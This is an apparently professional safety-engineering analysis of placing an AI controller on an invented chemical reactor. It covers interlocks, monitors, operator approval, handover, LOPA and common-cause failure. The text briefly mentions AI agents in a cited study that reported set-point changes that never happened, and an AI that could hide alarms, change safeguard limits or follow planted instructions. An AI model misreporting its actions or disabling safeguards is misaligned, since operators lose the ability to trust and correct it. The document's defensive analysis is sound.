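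Adelard's report, published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes three ways to justify using an AI that will sometimes be wrong. A company can show that the AI's errors are harmless, that other parts of the system prevent the harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it adds. The invented reactor's AI could make a harmful error, because its permitted range includes 65 °C with a fast feed. The company therefore has to show that something else would stop the accident.

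### Five questions

The team asks the same five questions about every safeguard:

1. Does it detect this error? A safeguard responds to something specific, such as a high temperature, and the error has to show up there.
2. Does it act within the process safety time? The answer has to allow for slow sensors, slow valves and the time an operator needs to think.
3. Is its action strong enough? Closing a valve quickly is no use if the accident can continue without the flow.
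4. Can the AI's failure, or its access, disable it? A false reading may mislead the AI and the safeguard together, and an account with engineering rights may let the AI change the safeguard's limit.
5. Can staff test it? A safeguard that has to act once in ten years can be broken for most of that time without anyone noticing.

A safeguard has to pass on all five points before the company can count on it for this accident. A safeguard that fails any of them may still be useful against a different accident.

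### The reactor's safeguards

A trip that stops the feed at 100 °C would not prevent the accident in a cold vessel, even though it acts within seconds and the contents decompose only above 170 °C. By the time the vessel has warmed from 65 to 100 °C, most of the dangerous material is already inside. If no heat has escaped, that warming has used up about 23% of the charge. Another 52% is still unreacted and can heat the vessel by a further 77.5 °C, to 177.5 °C (own arithmetic). The final temperature is the same with or without the trip. The trip would work in a warm vessel, where less unreacted material accumulates.

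An interlock that stops the feed whenever the vessel is below 75 °C does much better. At 75 °C the unreacted share is 40%, so the highest temperature is 75 + 0.40 × 150 = 135 °C, 35 °C below the limit. Even if the AI then warmed the vessel to 90 °C, the top of its range, before any of the unreacted material reacted, the temperature would reach only 150 °C (own arithmetic). The interlock works because it acts at the start of the 40-minute build-up.

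This result depends on the feed rate and on the interlock having its own thermometer. The 40% applies to the normal feed rate, and a faster feed could leave more unreacted. At 75 °C, the vessel could reach 170 °C if more than 63% were unreacted (own arithmetic), so the laboratory has to measure the unreacted share at 75 °C with the fastest feed the pump can deliver. If the interlock shared a thermometer with the control loop, a reading 5 °C too high would let the feed continue down to 70 °C.

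A quench is an emergency injection of cold liquid or of a substance that stops the reaction. An automatic quench at 100 °C acts on the material already in the vessel, so it can still prevent the accident during the six-minute runaway. If the vessel warmed steadily from 65 to 170 °C in those six minutes, four would remain after it reached 100 °C (own arithmetic). A runaway speeds up, so the real time is shorter, possibly much shorter. The team has to find it by simulation and compare it with the time the sensor, logic and valve need, plus the time the liquid takes to mix in. If the margin is too small, the quench has to start at a lower temperature.

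The amount of liquid also matters. If the liquid is at 20 °C and has the same heat capacity as the contents, adding a tenth of the contents' mass would limit the peak to about 163 °C, which is uncomfortably close to the decomposition temperature. Adding half would limit it to 125 °C (own arithmetic), but the vessel needs enough empty space to hold that much.

The operator's chances of stopping the accident depend almost entirely on which alarm sounds. An alarm for "feed running in a cold vessel" leaves about 40 minutes before a dangerous amount has built up, more than the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends for a response. A high-temperature alarm leaves less than six minutes. The plant may not have the cold-feed alarm, though. If the hazard study recorded "longer batch" as the consequence of a low temperature, nobody would have had a reason to install it.

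| Safeguard on the invented reactor | Detects the cold feed? | In time? | Strong enough? | Protected from the AI? | Testable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip that stops the feed at 100 °C | Only once the runaway has begun | Too late, though it acts within seconds | No, 177.5 °C | Yes, if separate | Yes |
| Interlock that stops the feed below 75 °C | Yes | Yes | Yes, 135 °C | Yes, with its own thermometer and a limit the AI cannot change | Yes |
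| Automatic quench at 100 °C | Only once the runaway has begun | Yes, if it takes effect in the time left | Yes, with enough liquid | Yes, if separate | Valve and sensor yes, full effect rarely |
| Operator with a cold-feed alarm | Yes | Yes, about 40 minutes | Yes, by stopping the feed | Not if the AI can hide the alarm or explain it away | In exercises |
| Operator with a high-temperature alarm | Only once the runaway has begun | No, less than 6 minutes | Only by starting a quench | Not if the AI can hide the alarm or explain it away | In exercises |

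The table covers only one accident. Material also accumulates if the stirrer stops while the feed runs in a warm vessel, and the 75 °C interlock does not prevent this because the temperature is normal. That accident needs a different safeguard, such as the interlock that blocks the feed while the stirrer is off.

### Limits on values and combinations

Fixed limits on the values the AI may write are cheap. They can be a cap in the controller's software or a mechanical stop that keeps a valve from opening too far. Adelard accepts such limits as sufficient on their own only if the company can show that every combination of values within them is safe, which is realistic only for simple outputs.

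Raising the invented reactor's lower temperature limit from 60 to 75 °C is the obvious change and worth making, but it restricts only what the AI requests, while the interlock responds to the vessel's measured temperature.

Adelard remarks that a system with tight enough limits would avoid an immediate hazard even if a random number generator replaced the AI. Adelard means this as a warning that limits alone don't justify using AI, but it also suggests a quick test of the limits. If the team would be nervous about connecting a random number generator to the reactor, the limits are too loose. Passing is not enough, because random set points would hardly ever hold 65 °C and a fast feed for 40 minutes. Searching for the worst permitted sequence is a stricter test.

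A limit on combinations could tie the maximum feed rate to the measured temperature, with no feed below 75 °C and a fast feed only where laboratory data support it. A more refined version estimates the amount of unreacted material from how much has gone in and how much heat has come out, and stops the feed when there is too much for the vessel to survive a loss of cooling. This would let the AI use more of the safe range and, unlike a fixed table of feed limits, would respond if a new supplier's raw material reacted more slowly. But the estimate needs a flow meter, several thermometers and good reaction data, and small errors add up over a batch. The 75 °C interlock needs only one thermometer, so it makes sense to keep it for protection and use the estimate to guide production.

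### Monitors that check the AI while it runs

A simple table can't cover the outputs of more complex AI systems. For these, Adelard describes surrounding the AI with monitors, as engineers already do with other components they don't fully trust. An environment monitor checks whether the AI's inputs are within the conditions it was designed for. A health monitor checks the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty. A behaviour monitor checks whether the AI's outputs are within bounds the company knows to be safe.

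The monitors use three overlapping regions. The safe region contains the states in which the plant remains safe. The effective region contains the states in which the supplier has shown that the AI works properly. The operational envelope is where the company expects to use the AI, and should lie inside both other regions.

For the invented reactor, the safe region includes every state from which a loss of cooling would leave the contents below 170 °C. Suppose the AI was trained and tested only on batches between 78 and 85 °C. A vessel at 76 °C with a normal feed is still safe, but nobody has shown that the AI works at that temperature, so the monitor should hand over to ordinary control while there is time. A vessel at 65 °C with a fast feed leaves the safe region once enough material has accumulated. In practice, an AI can also give a wrong output in the middle of its effective region,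 for a rare combination of inputs that nobody tested.

The three kinds of monitor don't deserve equal trust. An environment monitor can easily reject a temperature of 300 °C as implausible, but recognising that a situation differs from the training data is much harder, and the software for doing so learns from that same data. Adelard advises against relying heavily on it. Health monitors usually depend on the AI's own confidence value, which Adelard says no one should treat as a probability or use to calculate reliability. Protection therefore relies mostly on the behaviour monitor, which only needs to check whether a command's result stays in the safe region, not whether the command is the best one.

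Every monitor also needs a response for when it finds a problem, such as replacing the command. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas et al., 2024) describes a decision aid that does this in a simulated formaldehyde plant. A model based on the plant's physics recommends a range, for example a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning picks an exact value, such as 5.6. If the value falls outside the range, the aid discards it and uses the model's recommendation.

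The replacement must also be safe. In Rosenthal's distillation experiment, the replacement had drifted along with the column. The invented reactor has a better one, because stopping the feed is safe at any temperature and only makes the batch take longer. Not every process has such an action, and at the ICI reactor even freezing the controls was dangerous.

Monitors become less effective as the AI gains freedom. When an AI plans long sequences of actions across several connected systems, Adelard expects that nobody will be able to tell in advance which ones are safe. The monitor can then react only once the plant approaches or enters an unsafe state. That may be acceptable on the invented reactor, where a cold vessel with a running feed gives 40 minutes' warning, but not on equipment that fails within seconds.

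Tight monitoring also has drawbacks. The smaller the permitted region, the less the AI can improve the plant's operation, and a monitor that shuts the plant down without good reason puts extra demands on the safety system. An AI confined to a region the company can properly monitor may be hardly better than the controller it replaced.

### Pairing AI with something simple

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States suggest that in many applications the effective solution is to deploy the simplest possible technology alongside the AI, to prevent the AI's unknown failures from causing harm. Engineering standards call for technology that is as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it fails and few types of failure remain unknown. An AI falls well short of this standard. The regulators add that AI may be the wrong choice if it complicates an otherwise straightforward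 system.

This argument is appealing because nobody has to predict what the AI will do. A hard-wired version of the 75 °C interlock could consist of a thermometer, a relay and the pump's power supply, with no software or network connection. It would cut the pump's power when the vessel is cold, whether the AI had misread a sensor, learned from a bad score or followed a planted instruction. No network account could change its limit, and a technician could test it in a few minutes.

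A simple device can still fail to prevent the accident. The feed trip at 100 °C is as simple as the interlock, but it gives no protection against a cold feed. The team needed the hazard analysis and the temperature calculation to choose between them. A hard-wired limit is also inconvenient when the recipe changes, and people bypass inconvenient safeguards, as the staff did at the plant in AIChE's account of the disabled pressure protection.

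Some dangers depend on so many measurements that no simple device can detect them. The three nuclear regulators accept that conventional technology can't effectively intervene in some applications, and that AI would be very hard to justify where the consequences of failure are high enough. So in some cases, the lack of a simple safeguard is a reason to withhold authority from the AI.

CISA and its partners expect that as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed set points to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns across many readings. Such a system might detect a blocked cooling line earlier than any single limit would. But if it is trained on plant data to recognize normal operation, it can misjudge situations missing from that data. Anomaly detection is useful for early warnings, but the fixed limit should stay in place as a backup.

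CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer where data leave the plant's network, with an intermediate store that staff can audit. If the link can physically carry data only outwards, an AI outside the network can't send commands back through it, whatever its software does. A company that gives an AI write access can still use such a link for part of the plant. On the invented reactor, the safety system could send out its temperature readings through a one-way link, so that the AI and the operator can see them but nobody can use the link to change a limit. A one-way link can't stop wrong advice from the AI, because an operator who follows it makes the change by hand.

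### Switching the AI off in mid-batch

CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for switching to it. They also advise companies to keep control over when to disable AI features built into a supplier's equipment. Adelard points out that a company with a conventional system able to do the AI's job would probably use that instead, so in many applications the fallback will be a person. The invented reactor is an easier case because ordinary controllers can run the standard recipe.

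But the standard recipe is a dangerous fallback for a cold vessel. Suppose a monitor switches the AI off after 40 minutes at 65 °C with a fast feed, when 75% of the charge is unreacted. The ordinary controls take over and start warming the vessel to 80 °C. This is correct for a normal batch, but here it could start the runaway that the monitor was meant to prevent. Without cooling, the vessel could get as hot as 192.5 °C.

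A safer fallback would stop the feed, keep full cooling available, and hold the temperature while the accumulated material reacts slowly. It would warm the vessel in small steps only after that material had reacted. A chemist has to confirm this procedure for the real mixture, and the team has to repeat the exercise for each stage of the batch. The fallback is also a control action, so it needs the same hazard analysis as any other.

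The handover can also fail. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue that a nuclear plant should share control between AI and people only if the risk of passing control between them is acceptable. Their example, from Arkansas Nuclear One, an American power station, involves ordinary automation. In 2010, the transfer of control-rod operation from automatic to manual there was not properly completed. Reactor power rose too high within about 40 seconds, and coolant pressure rose with it.

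Mascherona and colleagues at the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald used STPA to list ways a handover can become unsafe. The automation may request help too late, after the process has entered a critical phase. It may stop checking for faults before the person has finished taking over. The person may take control without knowing the state of the process, leave the takeover incomplete, or hand control back while the fault persists.

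All of these could happen on the invented reactor. If the AI releases the feed and the temperature set point but the operator takes over only the feed, nobody is managing the temperature. The screen should show who controls each one, and the AI should have to keep the feed stopped until the operator has accepted both. The operator also needs to know how much unreacted material is in the vessel, because 65 °C on the thermometer may look harmless to someone who has just arrived. The controller's log is a better basis for briefing the operator than an account written by the AI, because Joo and Kim's agents reported set-point changes that had never happened. CISA and its partners advise giving the AI a separate identity in the logs so that staff can tell its commands from those of people and other machines.

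### What experiments show about operators

The cold-feed alarm gives the operator enough time, but this helps only if they notice and understand the alarm. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested this in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), using the simulated formaldehyde plant and 92 people in four groups of 23. The participants were chemical engineering master's students and some staff, with an average age of 25. In the hardest of the three tasks, the temperature control in the heat recovery section failed and set off a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the field was assumed to have made the repair.

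One group saw the alarms without prioritisation, and another had a system that put the critical ones first. In the hard task, participants with prioritised alarms kept control for longer, and the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm less often. In the two easier tasks, which had no alarm flood, prioritisation made little difference. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen sped up responses in one of the easier tasks but had no clear effect on the outcome of the hard one.

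The evidence for a difference in errors is fairly weak. Its p-value was 0.034, so a gap at least that large would appear by chance about three times in a hundred, and Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests on this pair of groups. Even if the displays were equally good, one or two results below 0.05 would be expected (own arithmetic). The evidence for the longer time in control is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002. Together, the two results support letting an AI thin out alarms, provided it ranks them correctly. An AI that moved the cold-feed alarm to the bottom of the list would take away the operator's 40 minutes.

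Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the same simulator to test AI advice with 48 participants, most of them students. The decision aid identified the fault, made predictions up to ten minutes ahead and recommended an action. People who had it responded faster to two faults in the methanol tank's nitrogen supply. In the overheating task, the most complicated situation, reaction and response times did not differ significantly between people with and without the aid.

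However, participants with the aid apparently understood the plant less well without noticing it. During each task, the experimenters asked participants about the plant's current state and what would happen next. Those with the aid scored lower on monitoring and intervention, and on the overall index, but when both groups rated their own awareness afterwards, the ratings did not differ significantly. On the workload questionnaire, participants with the aid reported less frustration, but overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, although Mietkiewicz and colleagues say that the aid can reduce mental workload.

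These results don't show how often participants would reject dangerous advice, which is what an assessor most needs to know. All three faults were in the plant, and the aid was there to help solve them. The students may also behave differently from operators with twenty years in a control room. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a more realistic study in a replica control room for an electricity grid. The study sought participants with substantial experience, but it tested them individually instead of as a team.

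There is still a good case for early advice. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the AI panel on the formaldehyde simulator displayed the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. A similar panel on the invented reactor could show the build-up of unreacted material while the temperature still looked normal. This would help an operator whose plant had no cold-feed alarm, as long as the panel did not depend on the AI that had caused the build-up.

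### Over-reliance and lost skills

Adelard notes that operators may trust an AI too much because they overestimate what it takes into account, doubt their own ability in a complex task, or have seen it succeed on easy cases. They may also keep trusting an AI that was accurate at first but became less so as the plant changed. Operators can also trust an AI too little. If it raises too many false alarms, they learn to ignore it and then miss a real one.

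*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an example from outside industry, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see the system's assessment before they confirm or change it, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time. Yet only 18% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

The agreement rate alone doesn't prove that officials approve blindly, because the system may be right about the many prisoners it does not flag. A prison assessment also differs from a set point, whose effects appear within minutes or hours. Still, many companies would choose a similar procedure for an AI in a control room, with a proposal on the screen and a button to accept it. The paper suggests that the proposal acts as an anchor because the official never has to form a separate judgement. A control room could counter this by having operators enter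 their own choice of temperature and feed rate before they see the AI's proposal, at least for the most important changes.

Operators can also lose their skills gradually. To counter this, CISA and its partners recommend training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses, and to know what to do when its output is wrong. Adelard goes further and expects operators to be able to do the AI's task themselves, manually or with conventional tools. It also notes that companies may adopt AI in order to employ less skilled, cheaper operators. A company that did this could not count on its operators to correct the AI.

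There is little evidence on how quickly such skills decline in chemical plants. HSE lists research for 2026/27 into the effects of cognitive offloading (leaving mental work to a machine) in major-hazard industries and critical infrastructure. In the meantime, the invented plant could require each operator to run a batch by hand every few months. Manual operation also has risks, as the British dye factory showed, so some of this practice should be done on a simulator.

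### Should a person approve each command?

Requiring human approval lets a person stop a wrong command before it takes effect. CISA and its partners recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. They argue that operators add context, catch errors, and keep the practice they will need in an emergency. Adelard considers human approval of all or key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses of AI. But approval may be unsuitable for systems that must decide quickly or process large volumes of data.

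The agencies' warning that problems can escalate before operators notice applies most directly to a person who only watches and steps in when something looks wrong. Approval in advance avoids that delay only if the person can recognise the bad command at the time. The three nuclear regulators' criterion is whether a person can verify the AI's output within a reasonable time. If a person can't, the plant needs either an AI that works properly or a more robust system that can handle its failures.

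On the invented reactor, the person approving the AI's proposals has enough time to step in but would find it difficult to recognize a dangerous one. "Lower the temperature to 65 °C" sounds cautious, and a faster feed might seem a sensible way to make up for lost production. If the AI reached the same point in ten small steps, each request would look even more ordinary. An AI that made a proposal every ten minutes would ask for 48 approvals in an eight-hour shift, and it is hard to stay critical when most of them are fine. An explanation from the AI may not help. Adelard doubts that current systems can explain their outputs meaningfully, and notes that a wrong but plausible output may show no symptoms.

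Operator approval becomes more useful if requests are rare and each one shows the temperature the vessel could reach without cooling. The AI could make small changes between 78 and 82 °C without asking, but would need approval to leave that range or to restart the feed after a cold phase. Software separate from the AI would calculate the temperature shown with each request. An operator would be much less likely to approve a request out of habit when it would raise this temperature from 117.5 to 177.5 °C.

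The roles can also be reversed. Adelard suggests using AI as an independent check that alerts the operator when it disagrees with them. On the invented reactor, the operator would choose the set points and the AI would warn about a cold feed. The operator would stay in practice, and the AI would not need write access. But the company would lose some of the optimisation it wanted, and the operator would learn to ignore the warnings if there were too many.

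Whichever arrangement it chooses, the company can test how reliable operator approval is. In simulator exercises, trainers can mix dangerous proposals with ordinary ones and count how many of the dangerous ones the operators reject. These can include proposals that reach a cold, fast feed in small steps. The exercises should take place in a quiet training room and also, without notice, late in a shift, because operators approve commands when they are tired too. Until the company has these results for its own staff, it should treat approval as an addition to the 75 °C interlock, which stops the feed even if the operator has just pressed "accept".

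## Estimating how often the safeguards would fail together

On the day the AI cools the vessel, the 75 °C interlock and the quench may both be broken, and the operator may miss the alarm. The hypothetical reactor explodes only if all three safeguards fail on the same occasion, and the company has to estimate how often that would happen.

### Layer of protection analysis

Companies usually make this estimate with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Several chemical companies first developed it internally, according to Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. Bridges and Dowell are two of the method's originators. The analyst takes one accident sequence, from one initiating event to one outcome, and multiplies:

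accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × probability that the first layer fails × probability that the second layer fails × …

The analyst then compares the result with a tolerable frequency, which the company sets lower for worse outcomes. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* gives the example of a safety function with a probability of failure on demand of 0.005. It fails once in 200 demands, so with one demand a year the dangerous event happens once in 200 years.

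The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and the initiating event. If they don't, Bridges and colleagues require a fault tree or an event tree, which can explicitly represent a part that layers share. They expected companies to use LOPA for only 1% to 5% of the scenarios in a hazard study, mainly those that the team found confusing. An AI with access to several layers makes a scenario confusing enough to qualify for LOPA, but it also makes it harder to show that the layers are independent.

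### The reactor's result

The company in the invented example tolerates one explosion in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 a year. It assumes the AI runs a fast feed into a cold vessel once every ten years. It does not count the cooling as a safeguard, because the accumulated material can release heat faster than the cooling removes it.

| Case (all figures invented) | AI errors a year | Alarm and operator | Cold-feed interlock | Quench | Explosions a year |
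|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes only the two set points | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.000005 |
| AI also ranks the alarms | 0.1 | No credit | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| AI writes only the set points but errs twice a year | 2 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

In the first case, the result is half the target. In the second, the AI whose error starts the accident also decides how prominently to show the operator the warning. If it has mistaken the cold vessel for a normal one, it will probably rank the cold-feed alarm as unimportant for the same reason. So the company can't count the alarm as a safeguard, and the result is five times the target.

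The formula can also show how often the reactor can tolerate an AI error. The three layers together let through one error in 20,000, so the reactor can tolerate one every five years. Without the alarm they let through one in 2,000, so it can tolerate only one every 50 years (own arithmetic).

In the third case, the result is ten times the target even with every layer in place, and the probabilities used to calculate it no longer have the same meaning. An interlock usually breaks without anyone noticing and stays broken until a test or a demand reveals it. If staff test it every T years and it breaks at a constant rate λ, each breakdown lasts half the interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand is about λ × T / 2. With a yearly test, 0.005 corresponds to one breakdown in 100 years (own arithmetic). This formula assumes that demands are rare, and Lundteigen sets the limit at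 one a year. The interlock acts as soon as the vessel falls below 75 °C, before the operator can respond, so it faces both of the AI's errors each year, which exceeds that limit.

When demands are frequent, the AI will probably make an error after the interlock breaks and before the next test. How often the interlock breaks then matters most, and further AI errors make little difference. When demands come more than twice as often as tests, Bridges and colleagues drop the initiating event from the calculation and start from the failure rate of the first layer. At two errors a year, both methods give 0.0001 for the reactor. At 20 errors a year, the ordinary formula gives 0.001 and the corrected one still gives 0.0001 (own arithmetic). The correction holds only if someone notices the broken interlock the first time it fails to act. Otherwise, every further AI error is another chance for the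 alarm and the quench to fail.

### What belongs in a layer's probability

The interlock's 0.005 probability of failure has to account for everything that could keep it from working, including human error. Bridges and colleagues criticise the usual calculation for safety instrumented systems because it covers only the instruments, and not errors such as a technician forgetting to remove a bypass or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way.

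Their best evidence concerns relief valves. Studies by several companies put the valve's own probability of failure at 0.001 to 0.02. The probability that someone had left closed an adjacent isolating valve tagged as locked open was about 0.01 to 0.04. The committee writing a textbook on the subject therefore set the probability of failure for such an arrangement at 0.1 until a site could prove it was lower.

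If staff at the invented reactor accidentally left the interlock bypassed for 1% of the year, less than four days, its probability of failure would rise from 0.005 to about 0.015. The estimated frequency would then be 0.000015 a year, which no longer meets the target (own arithmetic).

Analysts whose risk estimate misses the target may want to multiply it by the share of the year in which an error could do harm. Bridges and colleagues accept this discount only if staff confirm beforehand that the equipment works, for example with a dummy batch. They describe an eight-hour batch in which a loss of cooling is dangerous for only two hours. Counting only those two hours understates the risk, because the cooling may have failed earlier without anyone noticing. Similarly, an AI can do harm only while the feed runs, but if it drifted last week, or began to receive a false temperature, it will still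 be wrong when the next feed starts.

### Recalculating the factory vehicle

Chambers included a LOPA worksheet for the self-driving factory vehicle. In its first row, the AI's performance drifts, and a navigation error leads to a collision with an object. Chambers puts this error at once in ten years and sets a target of 0.00001 collisions a year. There are four protection layers:

| Layer | Probability of failure | Chambers' note on independence |
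|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector inside the vehicle | 0.1 | May fail with the AI if both learned from similar data |
| Operator's remote override | 0.1 | Depends on operator fatigue and response time |
| Second collision-avoidance system using laser distance measurement | 0.01 | Different sensor and algorithm reduce shared failures |
| Hard-wired emergency stop, pressed by an operator | 0.1 | Hardware, independent of the AI software |

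Multiplying all the figures gives a frequency of 0.000001 a year, a tenth of the target. But this calculation leaves out the notes on independence. If the anomaly detector fails whenever the AI does, because the situation is new to both, the frequency rises to 0.00001 a year, which leaves no margin.

The remote override and the emergency stop both need an operator. Chambers notes that the stop button is independent of the AI's software, but somebody has to see the danger and press it, and a tired or distracted operator may do neither. Assigning the two tasks to different people on the same shift would not help, because Bridges and colleagues count any work group only once in a scenario. With the operator counted once and the detector removed, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, ten times the target (own arithmetic).

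The laser system is now the strongest remaining layer, but its 0.01 is doubtful too. The vehicle's main AI already uses laser measurements as well as cameras, so the two systems' sensors are only partly different. If the laser system were credited with only 0.1, the result would be 0.001 (own arithmetic).

An initiating event that happens once in ten years is also a poor model of drift. A vehicle whose AI has drifted will make the same mistake every time it meets the same situation, perhaps several times a shift, until someone corrects it. One episode of drift could therefore test the safeguards hundreds of times.

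Chambers concludes that companies can't assume protection layers are independent when AI is involved. Nine years earlier, Chambers (2016) warned that LOPA is not well suited to complex systems, and that it is hard to demonstrate that an operator's tasks are independent. The worksheet has no rule for how a doubt about independence should change the numbers. A simple rule would be to give a layer no credit until someone has resolved the doubt.

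### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Removing a layer completely is the harshest correction. For duplicated hardware, engineers usually use something milder, the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a common cause, such as a power cut or a mistake in calibration. Beta (β) is the share with a common cause. If each of two identical components fails with probability p, then

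probability that both fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term is the common cause, and the second is the chance that both fail separately.

Suppose the company installs a second, identical cold-feed interlock. If the two were independent, they would both fail with probability 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025. With a beta of 10%, the probability is 0.0005 + 0.00002 = 0.00052, about 20 times higher (own arithmetic), and almost all of it comes from the common cause. A third identical interlock would hardly help, because in this model the common cause disables that one as well. The money would be better spent on a different kind of safeguard, or on removing the common cause.

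Different safeguards can also fail together. For example, material that plugs a relief valve may also plug the safety system's sensors, according to IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries (IEC, 2003). The standard calls for companies to examine independence, diversity, physical separation and common causes of failure, both among the protection layers and between those layers and the basic control system.

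The invented reactor can tolerate very few common-cause failures. Its interlock and quench fail together with probability 0.0005 if their failures are independent. A common cause that disabled both safeguards in one demand out of 2,000 would use up the whole margin to the target (own arithmetic). For example, the same technician might calibrate both thermometers against a faulty reference instrument. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure probabilities would not reveal such a cause, because each probability could still be acceptably low.

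Beta comes from judgement and experience with similar equipment, but there is little such experience for an AI and its monitor. Beta could be small for a random computer fault and close to 100% for a situation missing from the training data of both. For the vehicle, the simplest approach is to ask what share of the AI's errors would also mislead the anomaly detector. If that share is 20%, the detector's probability of failure rises from 0.1 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. With the operator counted once, the result is 0.000028 a year, almost three times the target (own arithmetic). A company could estimate the share by collecting situations where the AI went wrong and checking how many the detector flagged.

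A backup copy of the AI is a particularly weak safeguard. Many ordinary control systems have a second controller on standby, but the safety consultancy Kenexis explains in an episode of its podcast about the standard that the 2016 edition does not count it as independent, because the two controllers share firmware and other parts. The backup also takes over only if the system detects that the first controller has failed, and an AI that confidently writes a wrong set point would not trigger the switch.

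### What a control system may claim under IEC 61511

An AI that works through the basic control system is subject to the standard's limits on that system. One limit is that when the control system causes the accident, its assumed rate of dangerous failures can't be lower than one in 100,000 hours. According to the Kenexis podcast, this limit appears in both the 2003 and 2016 editions. The podcast's host, Ed Marszal, who sits on ISA 84, a committee that works on the standard, says most companies round the limit to once in ten years, the figure in the reactor's first case.

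Marszal considers the limit very pessimistic for ordinary control loops. In a small plant with 100 loops, it would mean ten failures a year, which is more than plants experience. He still defends the limit because people can switch a loop to manual or change it without formal approval. To claim a lower rate, a company has to design, operate and test the loop as a safety-critical controller under the standard.

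The lowest error rate a company may assume for an AI is once in ten years, and no long record suggests that the true rate is lower. Without the alarm layer, the invented reactor would meet its target only if the AI erred no more than once in 50 years. To claim a rate that low, the company would have to meet the standard's requirements for a safety-critical controller, which would be difficult for a system that lacks a full specification of correct behaviour.

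The other limits concern the control system as a protection layer:

| Question | Limit in IEC 61511 |
|---|---|
| How much can one layer in the basic control system reduce the risk? | By a factor below 10 in the 2003 edition, and at most 10 in the 2016 edition |
| How many such layers count if the control system caused the event? | One |
| How many count if something else caused it? | Two |

In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal explains the last two rules with a furnace that heats liquid in tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and may burst. The same control system controls the flow, shows the operator a high-temperature alarm, and turns the flame down automatically. The standard allows two uses of that system in a single scenario, and a failure that starts the scenario counts as one. If the flow controller failed, the company can count either the alarm or the automatic reduction as a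 safeguard, but not both. If a separate pump failed instead, the company may count both.

The invented reactor's AI causes the event through the basic control system, and the cold-feed alarm on the operator's screen already takes the one place left for a safeguard in that system. The interlock and the quench therefore have to be outside it. If the company programmed the interlock into the basic control system to save money, it would have to choose between the interlock and the alarm, and could claim no better than 0.1 for either. The estimate would then be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, a hundred times the target (own arithmetic).

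It is also debatable whether the alarm should count as a layer. AIChE's *Errata LOPA Table 6.4 page 96*, which reproduces a table from the original LOPA textbook, allows the basic control system to count as a layer only if it is not associated with the initiating event. Read strictly, this rule would give the reactor's alarm no credit even if the AI never touched it, and the result would be 0.00005. A separate alarm panel with its own thermometer would resolve the question.

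Marszal justifies allowing two uses with fault-tree calculations, which show that two layers can together reduce the risk by a factor of 100 if they share only the central processor and have separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves. A note to the 2016 edition of the standard lists other things that can link layers, including engineering tools and bypass tools. An AI whose account can use those tools is also a shared component, but it won't appear in a drawing of the sensors and valves.

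The invented reactor's three layers are supposed to reduce risk by a combined factor of 20,000. Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers* notes that the 2016 edition singles out cases that need a reduction of 10,000 or more from the safety system, the basic control system or both. With a claim that large, the company should calculate the effect of common causes, not just record that the layers look separate.

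### How much testing would prove a low error rate

A company could try to measure its AI's error rate instead of assuming it. Suppose the AI runs for T hours without a dangerous error. If errors come at a constant average rate λ, the chance of such a run is e^(−λT). When λ is 3/T, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one error would have been more than 95%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/T.

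To show fewer than one error in 100,000 hours, the AI has to run for about 300,000 hours without one, which is 34 years. If one error occurs along the way, the total rises to about 54 years (own arithmetic). The same reasoning applies to safeguards, with demands or tests in place of hours:

| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed for 95% confidence (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| AI errs less than once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
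| AI errs less than once in 50 years | 150 years |
| Interlock fails less than once in 200 demands | About 600 demands or realistic tests |
| Operator misses less than one alarm in ten | 29 exercises |

A company can run 29 exercises, so it can check the figure for its operators directly. Nobody tests one interlock 600 times either, but it consists of a thermometer, a relay and a switch. Other plants have used such parts for decades and recorded how they fail, while the AI has no comparable history.

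The 34 years must also be representative. Adelard explains that the data should contain the same kinds of situation as the AI's real task, in similar proportions. Thirty years at 80 °C with working sensors would reveal little about how the AI handles a thermometer that reads too high. Adelard also notes that developers often check a model during training on data taken from the training set, so good results on those checks don't replace a separate test.

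A new version of the AI may behave differently, so the count should start again unless the company can show that the change doesn't matter. Few companies would run one version of an AI for 34 years, and a system that learns continuously would never complete the test.

Plant staff also tend to undercount failures. Bridges and colleagues report that staff at sites that have run for about 20 years often believe their equipment is better than the textbook figures, but may leave out faults that someone found and corrected in time. The AI would also seem more reliable than it is if operators corrected its odd set points without recording them. On the invented reactor, the company should count every action of the cold-feed interlock and every correction by an operator, whether or not the batch was in danger.

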